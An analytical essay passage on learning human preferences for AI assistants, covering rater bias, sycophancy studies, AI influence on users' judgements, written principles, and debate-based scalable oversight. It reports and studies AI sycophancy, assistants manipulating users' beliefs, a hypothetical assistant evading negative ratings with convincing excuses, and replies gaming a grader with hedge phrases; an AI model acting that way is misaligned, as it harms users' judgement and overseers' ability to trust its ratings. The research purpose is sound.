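More ratings would not separate these explanations, because they would only make the estimate of the total more precise. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.22 with 100 ratings and about 0.007 with 100,000, but in both cases the developers would know nothing about how the total divides into its parts.

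Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a more general version, in which the log-odds equal a default plus attention multiplied by the value difference. The default is raters' pull towards one answer for reasons such as its format, and attention is how well they detect the difference that matters. Whatever values a researcher proposes, some set of defaults makes them fit the ratings perfectly. Attention adds further ambiguity, because raters might value the more candid answer 5 points higher but notice only a tenth of the difference. Candour would then contribute −0.5 to the log-odds of their choosing the less candid answer, and a default of 1.35 would bring the total to 0.85. An even split between two answers can also mean either that they are equally good or that nobody spotted what was wrong with one of them.

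Some distortions can be detected in the ratings. If a single set of scores explains people's choices, the log-odds of preferring A to B and of preferring B to C must add up to the log-odds of preferring A to C. Xing checked this on 15,001 votes between 32 models in Chatbot Arena. Departures from this rule made up 4.2 per cent of the variation, while chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average. The excess is small but statistically significant, so no single set of scores fits exactly. The excess might come from uneven attention, or simply from pooling different voters and requests.

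A steady bias towards flattery would pass this check. Suppose raters add a bonus to each answer in proportion to how flattering it is. The bonuses add up along any chain of comparisons just as real values do, so a reward model can fit the ratings perfectly while including the bonus in every score. The check can detect inconsistent mistakes, but sycophancy may come from a consistent one.

### Calling flattery a mistake

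Premise 2 of the target-choice argument is that the fault lay in what raters rewarded, but the ratings cannot show that it was a fault. Sharma and colleagues could measure how much matching a user's beliefs raised an answer's chances of being preferred, but the figure would be the same whether raters were biased or sincerely liked agreement. If Ruth and her uncle each press the thumbs-up button after reading some praise, the developers receive two identical records, although Ruth will regret her rating and her uncle has thought about his and stands by it.

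The definition of sycophancy also contains the judgement, because it refers to cases that call for correction. Anyone who calls an assistant sycophantic has therefore already decided which of the user's preferences should count.

This doesn't make the judgement wrong. Almost everyone would agree that Ruth needed to hear about the cancellations. But if developers rely on that agreement to choose a better target, the agreement supplies the judgement that value learning was meant to infer from people's behaviour.

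### Shared ideas of what a mistake is

Armstrong and Mindermann see some hope in the fact that people constantly judge one another's preferences and lapses of reason, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Developers could try to write those assumptions down, or get a model to apply them.

One possible assumption is about how people reach their decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These aims are opposites, but an observer could tell them apart by looking at her reasoning, which would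 use the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of her reasoning stand for, which is easy with labelled computer code and hard with a brain. Watching Alice in other games would also help in practice, but only because observers already assume a lot about what people are like.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, put shared ideas about mistakes to work in training. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each comparison then gets its own reliability,

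β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

where θ sets how much suspected bias the method tolerates and k sets how sharply it reacts. (This β multiplies the difference between two scores and has nothing to do with the drift penalty.) With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice that the judge thinks 90 per cent likely to be biased gets a β of about 0.02, and one it thinks 10 per cent likely gets 0.98. Three biased choices then have a combined initial pull on the scores of about 0.05, against 0.98 from one unbiased choice. The reward model follows the minority.

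The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. The model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time before this training, 1.8 per cent after training with the same β for every comparison, and 67.6 per cent after training with the judge's estimates. Both trained versions learned from the same simulated preferences, so the whole difference between them came from the error model.

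This is good evidence that an error model can correct badly biased ratings, but also that building one takes a lot of information. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four kinds where the judge did little better than guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the kinds that the judge tended to get backwards, and reversed its estimates for those. They chose the values of θ and k that best separated correct answers from biased ones.

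All of this relied on knowing the right answers, which probability theory supplies for some questions. For example, people who read about Linda, a former student activist, judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues admit that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, but say they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have found people less rational. That defence is fair in the Linda example and might extend to Ruth's overconfidence about her plan, but it does not extend to her liking for praise, because no experiment shows how much of that is irrational.

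### Comparing ratings made under different conditions

Developers might avoid relying on a judge by collecting ratings under several conditions and comparing them. Suppose the same raters see what came of each answer, and the share who prefer the flattering one falls from 70 to 35 per cent. The log-odds are now −0.62, a drop of 1.47. If the raters' values have not changed, their bias must have changed by 1.47, but the ratings do not show where it started or ended. The result depends on a further assumption (figures rounded):

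| Assumption | Value difference | Bias on first reading | Bias in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight is unbiased | −0.62 | 1.47 | 0 |
| First reading is unbiased | 0.85 | 0 | −1.47 |
| The biases are equal and opposite | 0.11 | 0.73 | −0.73 |

The first row implies that people value candour, and the other two imply that they value flattery. The second row is plausible because people who know that a business failed may blame an adviser for bad luck. The third uses an idea from economics. *Time is Knowledge* (2024), a paper about inferring preferences from choices and response times, considers people who choose under two opposite frames, such as different defaults for a savings plan. Recovering their undistorted preferences requires an extra condition, which holds, for example, if the two frames distort choices symmetrically. First impressions and hindsight may not distort ratings symmetrically.

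Adding conditions does not remove the need for an assumption. Each new condition gives the developers one more total but also one more unknown bias, so with ten conditions they have ten equations and eleven unknowns. The same holds for the rater's state of mind, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats as a possible source of distortion. Comparing tired raters with rested ones would show that tiredness affects ratings, but somebody would still have to decide that the rested raters are right.

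Ratings from several conditions can still narrow the possibilities if developers assume a limit on the size of the biases. Suppose no bias exceeds 1 point in either direction. The first ratings then put the value of the flattering answer minus that of the candid one between −0.15 and 1.85, and the hindsight ratings put it between −1.62 and 0.38. Together they leave a range of −0.15 to 0.38. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the option that does best in the worst case. Here the flattering answer could be worse than the candid one by at most 0.15, while the candid answer could be worse by as much as 0.38, so a developer following this rule would choose the flattering answer.

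Now suppose that developers trust hindsight more, allowing it a bias of only 0.5 and first impressions a bias of 2. The range becomes −1.12 to −0.12, and candour is better throughout. Neither the ratings nor the rule for acting on them has changed. The comparison usefully narrows a vague disagreement about flattery to a specific one about the size of two biases, but the developers still have to settle that disagreement by other means.

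Other kinds of evidence have similar limits. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) shows that researchers can recover the distribution of true labels from two or more imperfect human coders, assuming each coder is more likely to give the right label than any wrong one. Without that assumption, a solution with the labels swapped can fit the data equally well. If most raters mistake flattering answers for good ones, the assumption is false and leads to the wrong solution. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that adding two questions about whether an answer's worth exceeds fixed thresholds can reveal both its average score and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone cannot reveal both. But raters who are too generous to flattering answers may be just as generous on the extra questions.

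Developers can learn things from response times that they can't learn from choices alone. In data that Xing analysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A long pause before an evenly split verdict may therefore suggest that the choice was close. A quick click on answer A is harder to interpret, because Ruth might have been delighted by the praise or skipped answer B.

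Developers also cannot simply remove the bad raters. In a dataset of judgements about harm, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency varied continuously, with no separate group of unreliable people. A rater who always prefers flattery would also score among the best on a test of consistency.

### Whether a rough error model is enough

Developers may not need an exact error model. Suppose the raters in the example value the candid answer 1 point more than the other, but have a bias of 1.85 points towards the other answer. If the developers estimate the bias at 1.5, they infer that the raters value the candid answer 0.65 points more, which is the right direction and roughly the right size. Any estimate of the bias above 0.85 would lead them to prefer the candid answer.

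Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how far this holds in general. They first prove that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model of them can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong estimate of what they want. The proof relies on a contrived case in which the person departs from the model on exactly the actions that the researchers happened to observe.

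Their second theorem rules out such people by assuming, roughly, that the evidence always points towards one best estimate of the reward and counts more heavily against estimates further from it. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where c measures how sharply the evidence favours the best estimate. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward, so gradual improvements in psychology would pay off.

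Experiments supported this. In one, ten people tried to land a spacecraft in a simple video game, and a learner estimated the position of the landing pad from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect flying misjudged where they were trying to land. As Hong and colleagues made the learner's model of the players more accurate, its estimates steadily improved.

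The result is a good answer to anyone who thinks the error model must be perfect. But Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the correct model of the person would find a single correct reward, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They also measure model error by comparing how people pursuing the true reward act with how the model predicts they would act. They could calculate this because they had placed the landing pad themselves and so knew the true reward.

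Nobody knows the raters' true values in the way an experimenter knows where the landing pad is. A developer who assumes the raters are unbiased infers a value difference of 0.85 in favour of flattery. This predicts exactly the 70 per cent who chose flattery, so the model looks faultless. If the true value difference is −1, the same model implies that only 27 per cent should have chosen it. The error is large, but only someone who already knew the true value could detect it.

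A convenient default is also an unsafe approximation. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who can look only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. RLHF makes the same assumption about Ruth, who could not foresee the cancellations.

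More recent work offers better descriptions of particular errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) addresses biases in what people notice when they plan, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people always choose in the same way. Models like these should help most when a person is wrong about the world. Developers could estimate how much Ruth overrates her plan by comparing new owners' forecasts with what happened to their businesses, but they have no comparable record for estimating how much of her pleasure in praise is a mistake.

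## When the AI shapes the judgements it is trained on

Waiting for a later rating, or asking for one when the user is calmer, doesn't help developers if the assistant has changed the user's judgement in the meantime. Suppose Ruth keeps using the assistant for the nine months that her business lasts. She asks it why subscribers are leaving and, after the business closes, whether starting it was a mistake. When she then rates the original advice, her verdict depends partly on what the assistant has told her since.

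The assistant can change Ruth's beliefs, for example by blaming the closure on a hot summer instead of cancellations. It can change her values, if months of encouragement lead her to care more about boldness and less about her savings. It can also change how she reflects. In the earlier calculation, the order she saw her sister and her bank manager in determined whether she leaned towards security or adventure. An assistant that only suggests who to see next could produce either result without telling her anything false.

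Checking Ruth's accounts would expose a false story about the closure, but no record shows how much boldness should matter to her, and a suggestion to ring her sister looks innocent in any transcript. Developers also can't simply forbid the AI from influencing people, because telling Ruth about cancellations improves her beliefs, and good teachers often change what their pupils care about.

### How one conversation changes a verdict

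*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is separate from *ELEPHANT* and measured the effect of a single exchange with an AI. The study first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

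The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from such posts. Each read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community that they were wrong. GPT-4o wrote the affirming replies, and the researchers had it rewrite them to argue the opposite in the same style, according to their 2025 preprint of the same title. In one experiment, the researchers also varied the reply's tone. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and told the rest that an AI had.

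In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants learned about this instruction only afterwards.

The table gives the estimated effect of affirming replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales. Repair means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

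| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirming ones. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but this did not measurably weaken its effect on their judgement.

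These results make ratings given after a conversation hard to interpret. Someone who has become convinced that she was right will sincerely find a reply that agreed with her both pleasant and accurate. Participants often called the affirming assistant objective or honest, and others said the same of the disapproving one about as often.

Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that the replies influenced participants partly by leading them to think less about the other person's side of the quarrel, which an assistant can do without lying.

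The experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from affirmation raising people's confidence and how much from disapproval lowering it. Cheng and colleagues say that readers often took neutral replies as affirming. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The live experiment therefore shows that an assistant can influence people's judgement of their own conduct, but not which group judged better. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after the chat, not whether anyone later apologised.

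### What users approve of in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

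Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment instead. For beliefs, they looked for replies that confirmed doubtful claims or invented information. For values, they looked for users who handed their moral judgements to the assistant. For actions, they looked for users who handed over personal decisions, for example by having it write every message to a partner. A screening model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

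Severe potential was rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. The most common threat to accurate beliefs was sycophantic validation, which users usually asked for and then built on.

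The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't prove that users preferred the risky replies, because each rating covered a whole conversation, people who give ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But the pattern held across topics, so it isn't only that people rate conversations about relationships generously.

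A reward model might pass this preference on to an assistant. To test this, the researchers had Claude generate 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. A standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then chose the best reply from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the samples grew.

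The reward model showed no strong preference for disempowering replies, although users' ratings alone might have led us to expect one. This is mildly encouraging for the target-choice argument. But the model also did little to discourage such replies, and it sometimes chose one when a better reply was available. The test's grader was also imperfect. It sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to satisfy that grader might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

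### Absence of regret is not endorsement

Sharma and colleagues describe two groups of about 50 cases each in which users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. In one group, Claude had drafted or coached messages that people then sent to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In the other group, people had adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated, including elaborate conspiracy theories. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. The consequences included financial losses and legal trouble, yet most of these people said they still held their beliefs.

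Users' ratings followed a similar pattern. Conversations that showed signs of someone acting against her values received fewer thumbs-up than average, while those that showed signs of someone adopting a false belief received more.

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified cases. They treated expressions of regret as a sign that an action had gone against someone's values, so regret was bound to be common among the people who sent messages. They could recognise an adopted false belief from what the person said and did next, whether or not she regretted it. The two groups are also only illustrations, since the study's estimated rates of 0.018 per cent for actions and 0.048 per cent for beliefs imply about 270 and 720 such conversations in the whole sample. Even so, some people acted on a false belief, suffered for it and still believed it.

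Regret would plausibly be rarer in such cases because someone who believes that her relatives and the police are conspiring against her can treat every setback as further proof. By contrast, someone who sends a message that doesn't sound like her still knows how she normally talks, and may get an angry reply within the hour.

Someone who doesn't regret the advice does not necessarily endorse it on reflection. She may never have learned the facts, or she may have blamed the outcome on something else or adopted the assistant's own standard for judging it.

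Training an assistant to minimise regret could reward deception. Suppose two assistants give the same harmful advice to 100 people each. Sixty of the people advised by the first work out what went wrong and give it a thumbs-down. The second offers a convincing excuse in later conversations, so only ten people give it a thumbs-down. The advice did the same harm, but the first assistant's hindsight ratings are 40 per cent positive and the second's are 90 per cent positive, so training would favour the second.

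Single conversations can't show how often this happens. If a user regretted Claude's advice a week later and never mentioned it, her conversation would show no sign of it. In the December sample, the researchers found no clear case of someone adopting value judgements that were not her own. Such cases may be rare, or they may leave no sign in the transcript. The study also can't show what people would have believed without Claude, since some arrived with suspicions and there was no comparison group. The researchers recommend interviews, studies that follow users across conversations, and randomised trials.

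### Whose preferences should count

Better records of a person's judgements would not settle which ones to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this by assuming that developers know how a person would judge everything in every state of mind, and how the AI's actions change that state. The usual mathematical model of a learning agent scores every action with a single reward function. In the paper's model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, θ. An action a scores R_θ(a) and can also change θ, so developers have to decide which θ to use for each score.

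In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he gives the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one 100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. If Bob scores each theory by the values he holds just before seeing it, three theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that plans three steps ahead will convert him. If the original Bob scores all three, they earn −300, so the AI should leave him alone.

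Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts. They find that each either encourages unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be practical. The table lists five of the rules.

| Whose judgement counts | Case for the rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | The AI has no direct reason to change her mind | Early mistakes become fixed, and her later self may suffer |
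| The person at each moment | Each self judges what she is living through | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in retrospect | The AI gains by persuading her, whatever she wanted before |
| The person she would have become without the AI | She can still change her mind naturally | The AI cannot help her judge better than she would have alone |
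| Every self she could become, who must all find the result at least as good as inaction | No version of her is worse off | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

They compare ordinary RLHF to judging by the person's views at the end, because raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have persuaded the raters. On this account, flattery is one way an answer can sway the rater in its favour. Hindsight ratings also depend on the user's later views, so they can have the same problem if the user keeps talking to the assistant before giving the rating.

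Relying on the earlier self can do harm, though it seems safer. A therapy chatbot that followed a patient's initial preferences would encourage any unhealthy habits of thought he endorsed at the start, even if he was about to question them. Collecting his preferences again later might not help, because by then the chatbot could have entrenched the original ones.

This rule does not prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, although the AI has done well by his original standard.

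The scores alone cannot distinguish manipulation from education. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same scores can fit a different story in which we judge the influence differently. Suppose Bob scores his first violin lesson −100 and each later one 100, because he comes to love playing. Most people would approve of the lessons, although the scores match those for the conspiracy theories. The two cases differ in how his preferences changed and whether the change was good for him.

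The researchers are still cautiously optimistic. People often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even though they have no general theory of whose preferences should count, so AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

### Protecting the judgement from the assistant

Developers could protect the judgement by asking people whom the assistant has not influenced. Cheng and colleagues did something similar when they compared the models' verdicts with those of a Reddit community. This works only if the outsiders know enough about the case and apply the right standards, which is more likely to be true of Ruth's cancellation rates than of her wish for candour. Developers must also be able to find such people, which will become harder as more people take advice from similar assistants.

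Developers could instead estimate what Ruth would have thought without the assistant, by withholding it from a random group of similar users. This would give them the average judgement of people like her, not her own. If they used that average as the target, they would also penalise the assistant for improving its users' judgement.

Ruth could also set the standard before she starts, as she did when she ticked a box asking for blunt criticism. The assistant then couldn't raise its score just by teaching her to like praise. But this assumes that she understood what she was choosing and that nothing she learns later should change it. After a bereavement, she might have good reason to want gentler answers. Developers could let her revise the standard after some time away from the assistant, but they would have to decide how long she needs and what she should do in the meantime.

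A third option is to simulate outcomes independently of the assistant's answer, as hindsight simulation does. But the rater still sees the conversation, so this assumes that the conversation doesn't change her preferences. In the earlier calculation, the flattering answer A averaged 2 points in the simulation and the candid answer B averaged 5.5. Suppose the conversation convinces Ruth that launching boldly is worth 4 points whatever happens. A now scores 6 and beats B, though the simulated business fails just as often. Liang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving their shoppers a standard in advance, so their results relied on that standard as well as on simulated outcomes.

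These methods work well together when the standard is clear. Ruth could say beforehand that she wants a business that survives, a simulation could estimate whether it would, and an independent rater could check the result. They work less well when the assistant influences what she thinks about, because she can only set standards in advance for questions that have occurred to her.

Developers could also extend the earlier idea of training only on points of agreement. They would keep a comparison only if Ruth's judgements before and after the conversation both matched an uninfluenced outsider's. To find out how many comparisons this would leave, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss a decision with an affirming assistant, a critical one or nobody. They could then give everyone the same facts and, a month later, see where the groups' judgements still agreed.

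## Collecting considered judgements at scale

Developers would have fewer comparisons if they kept only those that survive checks of this kind, and Premise 3 also requires enough judgements to train on. Collecting judgements at scale raises three separate problems. Developers have to collect many judgements (volume), get judgements of work that raters cannot check (difficulty), and set a target when people's considered judgements differ (disagreement). A method can solve one of these problems without helping with the others.

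### Volume, difficulty and disagreement

At 30 seconds each, 11,000 comparisons take raters about 92 hours. Allowing 20 minutes each, so that raters can look up cancellation rates and think about what they want from an adviser, raises the total to about 3,670 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

A large company could easily pay for 11,000 comparisons once. But each new model produces different answers, which need fresh judgements, and 11,000 comparisons cover only a small part of what people ask about. A million comparisons at 20 minutes each would take about 333,000 hours.

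Developers could reduce the time by mixing careful and hasty judgements. If raters spend 20 minutes on one comparison in ten and 30 seconds on each of the rest, the 11,000 comparisons take about 450 hours. Developers could then use the careful judgements to estimate how the hasty ones go wrong, and correct for it. This works if haste distorts judgements consistently, for example by making most people overrate their own plans by a similar amount.

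Extra time helps much less when an answer is difficult to judge. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant for a five-year financial forecast, and it produces a spreadsheet with several thousand linked cells. After 20 minutes she may still have no idea whether the forecast is sound. She would have thought carefully, but her verdict would depend mainly on how professional the spreadsheet looks.

Raters can still disagree when they have plenty of time and understand the work. Suppose that, after careful thought, 60 per cent of people want an adviser to start with the flaw in a plan and 40 per cent want to hear its strengths first. More ratings would only measure this split more precisely. Because strong optimisation magnifies a majority's lead, the minority might rarely get the answer they had good reasons to want.

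### Written principles in place of raters

Constitutional AI, one of the two methods Belrose thought promising, mainly makes it easier to collect many judgements. In one stage, an AI judge reads a written principle and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices then train a reward model, just as people's choices would. If each choice takes five seconds, one judge can make 11,000 in about 15 hours, and many copies of the judge can work at once.

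The written principle replaces the rater's reflection. Its writer thinks about what good advice looks like, and the judge then applies the principle to requests the writer never saw. The judgements therefore depend heavily on the criteria in the principles.

Anthropic's principles come close to the definition of reflective endorsement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to avoid sycophancy, and to avoid fostering reliance on itself that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It counts reliance as acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. But if she has said she wants to improve her programming, the same help could be bad for her.

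Askell and colleagues apply this test to reliance, though, and use a different one for flattery. Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about how to be a good presence in someone's life, so that it serves people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. They observe that people often see flattery as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful. The second test relies on what people in general have learned about flattery, which is easier to find out than what a particular user would conclude. It would give the right answer for Ruth, but it might give the wrong one for her uncle, who has thought about praise for his poems and wants it.

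The same document lists what Claude should consider when helping a user, including their immediate desires, deeper goals, right to make their own decisions and wellbeing. Ruth's immediate desire is praise and her deeper goal is a business that survives, so Claude should mention the cancellations and then leave the decision to her. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, much as Yudkowsky limited what Fred's friend could do on Fred's behalf. But they give no formula for weighing these considerations and in most cases prefer good judgement to strict rules, so Claude has to work out for itself what Ruth would endorse.

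The rule against sycophancy in OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), is based on trust and the purpose of helping the user, and doesn't mention what the user would endorse on reflection. The substance of an answer to a factual question should stay the same however the user phrases it. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that breaks the traditional syllable pattern. An answer that only praises the haiku violates the rule, while one that also mentions the pattern complies.

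Users can override this rule with an explicit instruction, so the uncle can ask for only praise and get it, which suits him. But if Ruth gave the same instruction on the evening she wrote her plan, this rule alone would not protect her. The *Model Spec* relies here on a stated preference, and an instruction doesn't show how much thought the user gave it.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also explains why it thinks even a capable model needs such a document. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects such as mathematics, where there is an objective test of success, but argues that intelligence alone does not tell a model how to weigh one value against another. This is a clear concession to critics who make the restatement reply, because the company still has to decide what it wants before it can train a model to do it. Any employee can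 propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

### How well models follow their principles

Written principles don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. OpenAI's specification already prohibited sycophancy when the company released that update. This was a reasonable target, but the assistant also learned from other signals.

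Compliance seems to have improved since then. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on its own tests of the text-based parts of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI chose the test cases and wrote the standard, so the scores measure how far the models do what OpenAI asked, and give little evidence of whether users would endorse it. OpenAI also notes that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. Ashkinaze and colleagues' benchmark raised the same worry about premise 4.

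A 2026 Anthropic study, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position under challenge, praise ideas only as much as they deserved and speak frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

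The assistant can rarely check a user's claims on those subjects, and in a quarrel it gets only one side's account. We can't tell from these rates how much the constitution helped, because there is no comparison with a model trained without it. The classifier might also make more errors on spiritual matters, where it is often unclear what pushing back would involve. Still, the pattern suggests that principles work better when an answer can be checked against facts.

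### Critique and debate

Some work is too difficult for raters to judge without help. One way to help them is to have a model write a critique that points to possible mistakes. Ruth could not audit several thousand cells, but she could check one row if she read in a critique that it assumes no cancellations. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques.

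A critic can also mislead by raising false objections or leaving out real ones. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to prevent this. Two models defend different answers and attack each other's, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honest argument the best strategy. If so, the opponent's objections stand in for those the judge would have thought of with more time and knowledge.

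Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read. Two copies of a stronger model, which could read the story, each defended a different answer and could support it with verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

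People often have strong views about real controversies, unlike the events of a story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on claims about Covid-19, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Judges who saw two AI advisers argue were about 10 per cent more accurate than judges who heard from only one. The gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5 per cent for sceptics, so debate helped even those who started out wrong.

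The method also has to keep working as models become more capable than their judges. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated the chances of success for chains of oversight, in which each trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. They measured capability with Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games for each one lost. When the last system in the chain was 400 points above the first overseer, debate succeeded about 52 per cent of the time, and the three other kinds of oversight they studied succeeded less than 14 per cent of the time. Larger gaps made all four less reliable.

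These estimates bear directly on Pope and Belrose's suggestion that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next. They come from simplified games, so they don't predict how a real system would perform. But they show that such a chain can fail even if every step works fairly well.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy. Debate should help Ruth find out whether her plan accounts for cancellations, but it is less clear how it would help her choose between security and adventure. One debater could truthfully describe the satisfaction of running a bakery and the other the worry, so neither would have a lie to expose. This would resemble her talks with her sister and her bank manager, except that both debaters would speak in the same session. Her verdict might still depend on who spoke last.

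### Asking many people what is wise

Collective elicitation addresses disagreement by asking many people what a model should do and combining their answers by a stated rule. The rule matters because a simple vote would give the 60 per cent who want criticism first everything they asked for. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a more elaborate procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024).

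Participants start with a difficult request to an assistant, such as one for advice about an abortion. A language model interviews each of them about how the assistant should respond and why, until it reaches something the participant considers worth attending to for its own sake. The model summarises this on a card. A card for Ruth's case might describe an adviser who helps people see the risks they are taking. Participants then read short stories about somebody who used to act on one card's value and now acts on another's, and judge whether that person has become wiser. These judgements form a network called the moral graph, with arrows pointing from less wise values to wiser ones.

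The question about wisdom is a substitute for months of reflection. Participants consider an imagined change of mind and say whether it would be an improvement. People who disagree about what an assistant should say may still agree that one value keeps what was right about another and adds to it.

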